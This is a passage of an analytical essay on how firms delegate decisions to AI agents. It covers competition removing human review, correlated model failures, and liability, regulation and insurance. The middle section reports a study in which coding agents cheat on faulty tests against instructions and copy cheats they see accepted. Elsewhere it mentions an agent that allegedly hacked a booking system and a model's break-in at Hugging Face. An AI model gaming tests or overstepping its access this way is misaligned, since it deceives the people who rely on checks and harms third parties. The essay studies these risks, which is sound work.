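How quickly firms delegate is a separate question from which decisions they eventually delegate. AT&T took almost six decades to replace its telephone operators, but it replaced all of them. British financial firms have so far adopted agents quickly but given them little authority. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (The Star, December 2025) reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026. Among respondents to the 2026 UK survey, the share using agents was probably above 40%, but very few had broadly autonomous agents.

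Better AI would justify more delegation over time. In the refund example, dropping review makes sense once severe failures are rarer than about one in 3.75 million decisions. If the failure rate starts at one in a million and halves every year, it will reach that level in two years. A single retailer would need over a century of clean records to be confident that failures were that rare, but a thousand similar retailers that pooled their records would need only about six weeks. How soon a careful firm can justify dropping review therefore depends heavily on whether firms share failure data, although a careless firm can drop it today without that evidence.

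### Three forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread slowly in consequential work. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, which depends on how fast people and organizations change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to reorganize production around it. They also think firms have good commercial reasons to keep control of AI, because it makes too many costly mistakes when poorly controlled. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work.

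Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could gradually remove people from decisions, without any AI system trying to seize power. A firm that keeps people in roles that AI can fill more cheaply is at a disadvantage against firms that don't. Governments and cultural institutions face similar pressures, and all these organizations have less reason to serve people's interests once they no longer depend on people's work.

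A third group, which includes the think tank CSIS, expects missing insurance to slow adoption.

| Forecast | Speed | Extent | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as normal technology | Slow in consequential work | People keep control of important decisions | Organizations change slowly, and firms pay for most of the harm their agents cause |
| Gradual disempowerment | As fast as competition forces it | Eventually almost everything | AI can do nearly all work more cheaply, and nobody coordinates to keep people involved |
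| Missing insurance | Slower until insurers offer cover | Mostly what insurers will cover | Firms avoid risks they can't insure |

The insurance forecast looks weakest as a general claim, because firms adopted agents quickly without knowing whether they were covered. A lack of insurance also deters judgment-proof firms (those that couldn't pay a damages award) the least, even though their caution would do the most good.

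Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the evidence from finance and AT&T. It is less convincing where people outside the organization bear the losses, as they did near DuPont's plant. Their forecast also relies partly on regulation, which they regard as one reason AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work. Without new regulation, existing rules would still slow adoption in medicine and banking, but they never slowed it much in retail or marketing.

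On Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose influence over how the economy works even if agents decided every refund, loan and job application better than people do and each firm calculated its costs correctly. No firm's cost rule includes that loss, because no single firm causes much of it. The evidence on delegation can be used to test whether competition removes human review from a firm, but it is little help in predicting what would happen to governments or culture afterwards.

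### When competition makes a cautious firm delegate

Suppose two retailers, A and B, use the same refund agent with human review, and each would pay $1.5 million of a $5 million disaster. Dropping review would save a retailer $120,000 a year but add $135,000 to its own expected losses, so neither would drop it if it had no competitor.

Customers also get refunds faster without review. If only one retailer drops it, suppose that retailer wins customers worth $50,000 a year in profit from the other. These are the changes in yearly profit, after expected losses, compared with both keeping review:

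| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A: $0; B: $0 | A: −$50,000; B: +$35,000 |
| **A drops review** | A: +$35,000; B: −$50,000 | A: −$15,000; B: −$15,000 |

If B keeps review, A gains $35,000 by dropping it. If B drops review, A loses $15,000 if it also drops review and $50,000 if it keeps it. Each retailer is better off dropping review whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up $15,000 a year worse off than if both had kept it. Their customers and other victims bear another $315,000 a year in expected losses for each retailer. Both retailers would benefit from a rule that made them keep review.

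Competition leads a retailer to drop review only if the extra profit exceeds its net loss from doing so. A retailer that had to pay the full $5 million would lose $330,000 a year by dropping review, so $50,000 in extra profit wouldn't make up for it. Competition therefore mainly affects firms that were already close to dropping review, often because other people would bear most of the harm.

Competition can also encourage companies to keep review. Suppose a disaster would send customers worth $1 million in profit to the competitor. Dropping review then costs a retailer another $90,000 a year on average, so keeping it becomes the better choice whatever the other retailer does. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind. But as with older hazards, this does little to protect people who have no dealings with the company.

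This protection is also weaker because severe failures are rare. A retailer that stopped reviewing its agents' decisions would probably still go three years without one. An investor who compared its accounts with those of a retailer that kept reviewing would probably conclude that the more cautious retailer was badly run.

Nobody seems to have measured how much business a firm loses by keeping human review. Wu and colleagues' refund experiment can't isolate the benefit of speed, because the agent also offered a different deal. With these incentives, review would probably disappear first at small firms in competitive, lightly regulated markets and last longest where the firm itself would lose a lot from a failure, as a large bank would.

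### Failures that happen together

Firms that use the same AI model can fail at the same time, which may do more harm than the same number of separate failures. A firm that considers only its own risk would not account for this additional harm.

Suppose ten online pharmacies each have a 1% chance per year of an agent failure that stops deliveries for several days. If one pharmacy fails, customers use the others, and the harm is $1 million. If all ten fail together, many people can't get their medicine, and the harm is $30 million. If the failures are independent, the expected harm is about $100,000 a year. If all ten use one model and always fail together, it is $300,000. Each pharmacy still fails in 1% of years, so its records and cost estimates look the same in both cases, and none would pay more for a slightly worse model just to be different from the others.

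The Bank of England warns in its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) that common technologies and providers are connecting the parts of the financial system more closely. It adds that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. The Bank's earlier report, *Financial Stability in Focus*, gives the example of a weakness in a widely used model that leads many firms to misjudge the same risk.

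Agents could also cause trouble by reacting alike, even when each works as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) explains that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. For example, a million agents moving their owners' savings out of a shaky bank in the same minute could bring it down. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents might also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

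These warnings describe what could happen. The Bank considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far, and wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. It told Parliament in April that it was running scenarios and simulations, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that these would include tests for herding. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements to study agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets. Simulations can show how a crisis might develop but not how likely one is.

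Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote code to solve problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade cheating to pass the test. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

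A firm that tests its agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they cheat in a team. Suppose each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating. On average, about one cheats. But there is a 69% chance that at least one does, and if the others all see the cheating accepted and 94% of them copy it, the average number of cheaters rises to about ten.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. A less careful reviewer would have let more cheating code through and also taught the other agents that cheating was acceptable. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In networks of 256 agents, about 30% cheated three rounds after first seeing a cheat when the honest agents stayed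 silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

Vaid's random assignment makes this good evidence that agents copy cheating in such tasks. It is weaker evidence about firms, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and most experiments planted the first cheat. The habit also didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved to a second problem. One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A firm may therefore be able to prevent much of this copying by choosing a different model, as long as it tests its agents in groups.

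### Liability or regulation

Liability makes a firm pay after it causes harm, while safety regulation sets the precautions it must take beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between them on four conditions. He thought that two of them generally favor liability, because firms tend to know more about the risk than regulators do and liability costs less to run, and that the other two favor regulation, because firms may be unable to pay for the harm and victims may not sue.

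A retailer knows more than any official about its ordinary refund mistakes, so liability works better than regulation for those. It knows little about its agent's rare disasters. A regulator that received reports of severe failures from every firm could know more about them than any single firm does, but in most industries that would require a new reporting rule.

The case for regulation is stronger for firms that might be unable to pay for the harm their agents cause. These include small firms, but also larger firms whose agents could make the same expensive mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed.

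Victims' ability to sue varies a lot. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. That person might never have learned why they lost their place, and probably wouldn't have sued over it. A company that loses millions has a much stronger reason to sue, but it may have to work out whether to blame the model's developer, the cloud provider, the firm that set up the agent or the person who gave it the task.

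Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe four ways victims can seek compensation under American law. Victims can try to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care, or a product defect. Courts also hold people liable for abnormally dangerous activities even if they were careful, and hold employers liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend employers' liability to AI agents. This would matter a good deal for delegation, because a firm could then have to pay for its agent's wrongs even if it had supervised the agent carefully.

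For now, negligence is probably the most important route. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers liable without proof of carelessness. Negligence could be enough in the refund example, since a retailer that saves $120,000 by canceling a precaution worth $450,000 looks careless. But the victim would have to find out that the retailer had canceled review and show that review would probably have prevented the harm. Anat Lior, another law professor, notes that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That is harder when a customer file leaks, because the leak could have several causes.

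Public authorities can act when victims don't. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep documents about its model's break-in at Hugging Face. They may be considering action under existing consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws.

The best argument against detailed rules about human review is the cost of running them. Suppose 1,000 retailers use the refund agent without review. A severe failure would cost $5 million at 200 of them and $500,000 at the other 800. A rule requiring review everywhere would save a net $66 million a year at the 200 retailers and waste $60 million at the rest. Enforcing it could easily cost more than the $6 million difference. A rule covering only the 200 would do much better, but the regulator would have to know which retailers they were.

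Shavell concluded that using liability and regulation together is often best. For AI agents, this could mean leaving ordinary mistakes to liability and requiring firms to report severe failures and show they can pay for them. The Texas bond law similarly made oil producers cover possible cleanup costs without prescribing how they should drill.

### Insurers as regulators

Insurers might do some of a regulator's work. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it, and Trout lists ways to do so, such as funding safety research, charging riskier customers more, monitoring them, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety standards. But insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates. Trout expects insurers to help most with disasters that harm third parties, whom market pressure protects least.

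Critics have found plenty of cases where this failed. Insurers have underpriced risks to win market share, failed to coordinate with each other, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Competition between insurers can resemble that between the two retailers. An insurer that skips expensive inspections can charge less than one that does them, and it may be years before a rare disaster exposes the difference.

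Trout proposes a law requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialized insurer they own jointly. A joint insurer would have no competitors to undercut it and would see every claim involving the main models, so it could spot a common fault early. But it might be too lenient toward its owners, particularly about harm beyond what the insurance covers. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to emerge without government intervention. The requirement would itself be new regulation, so it can't restrain autonomy in the case considered here.

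Weil and colleagues also favor compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. For catastrophes too large to insure, they propose larger punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for the harm. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe might still be able to pay extra after a smaller accident that nearly became one. The prospect of that payment would give it a reason to take care before a catastrophe happened.

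Even voluntary insurance would affect how quickly firms hand decisions to AI agents, as well as how safely they do it. Weil and colleagues point out that insurance lets firms invest in AI even if they are too small to absorb a large loss. If insurers learned to price the risks of agents well and check how customers used them, more small firms might delegate decisions, and do so more carefully.
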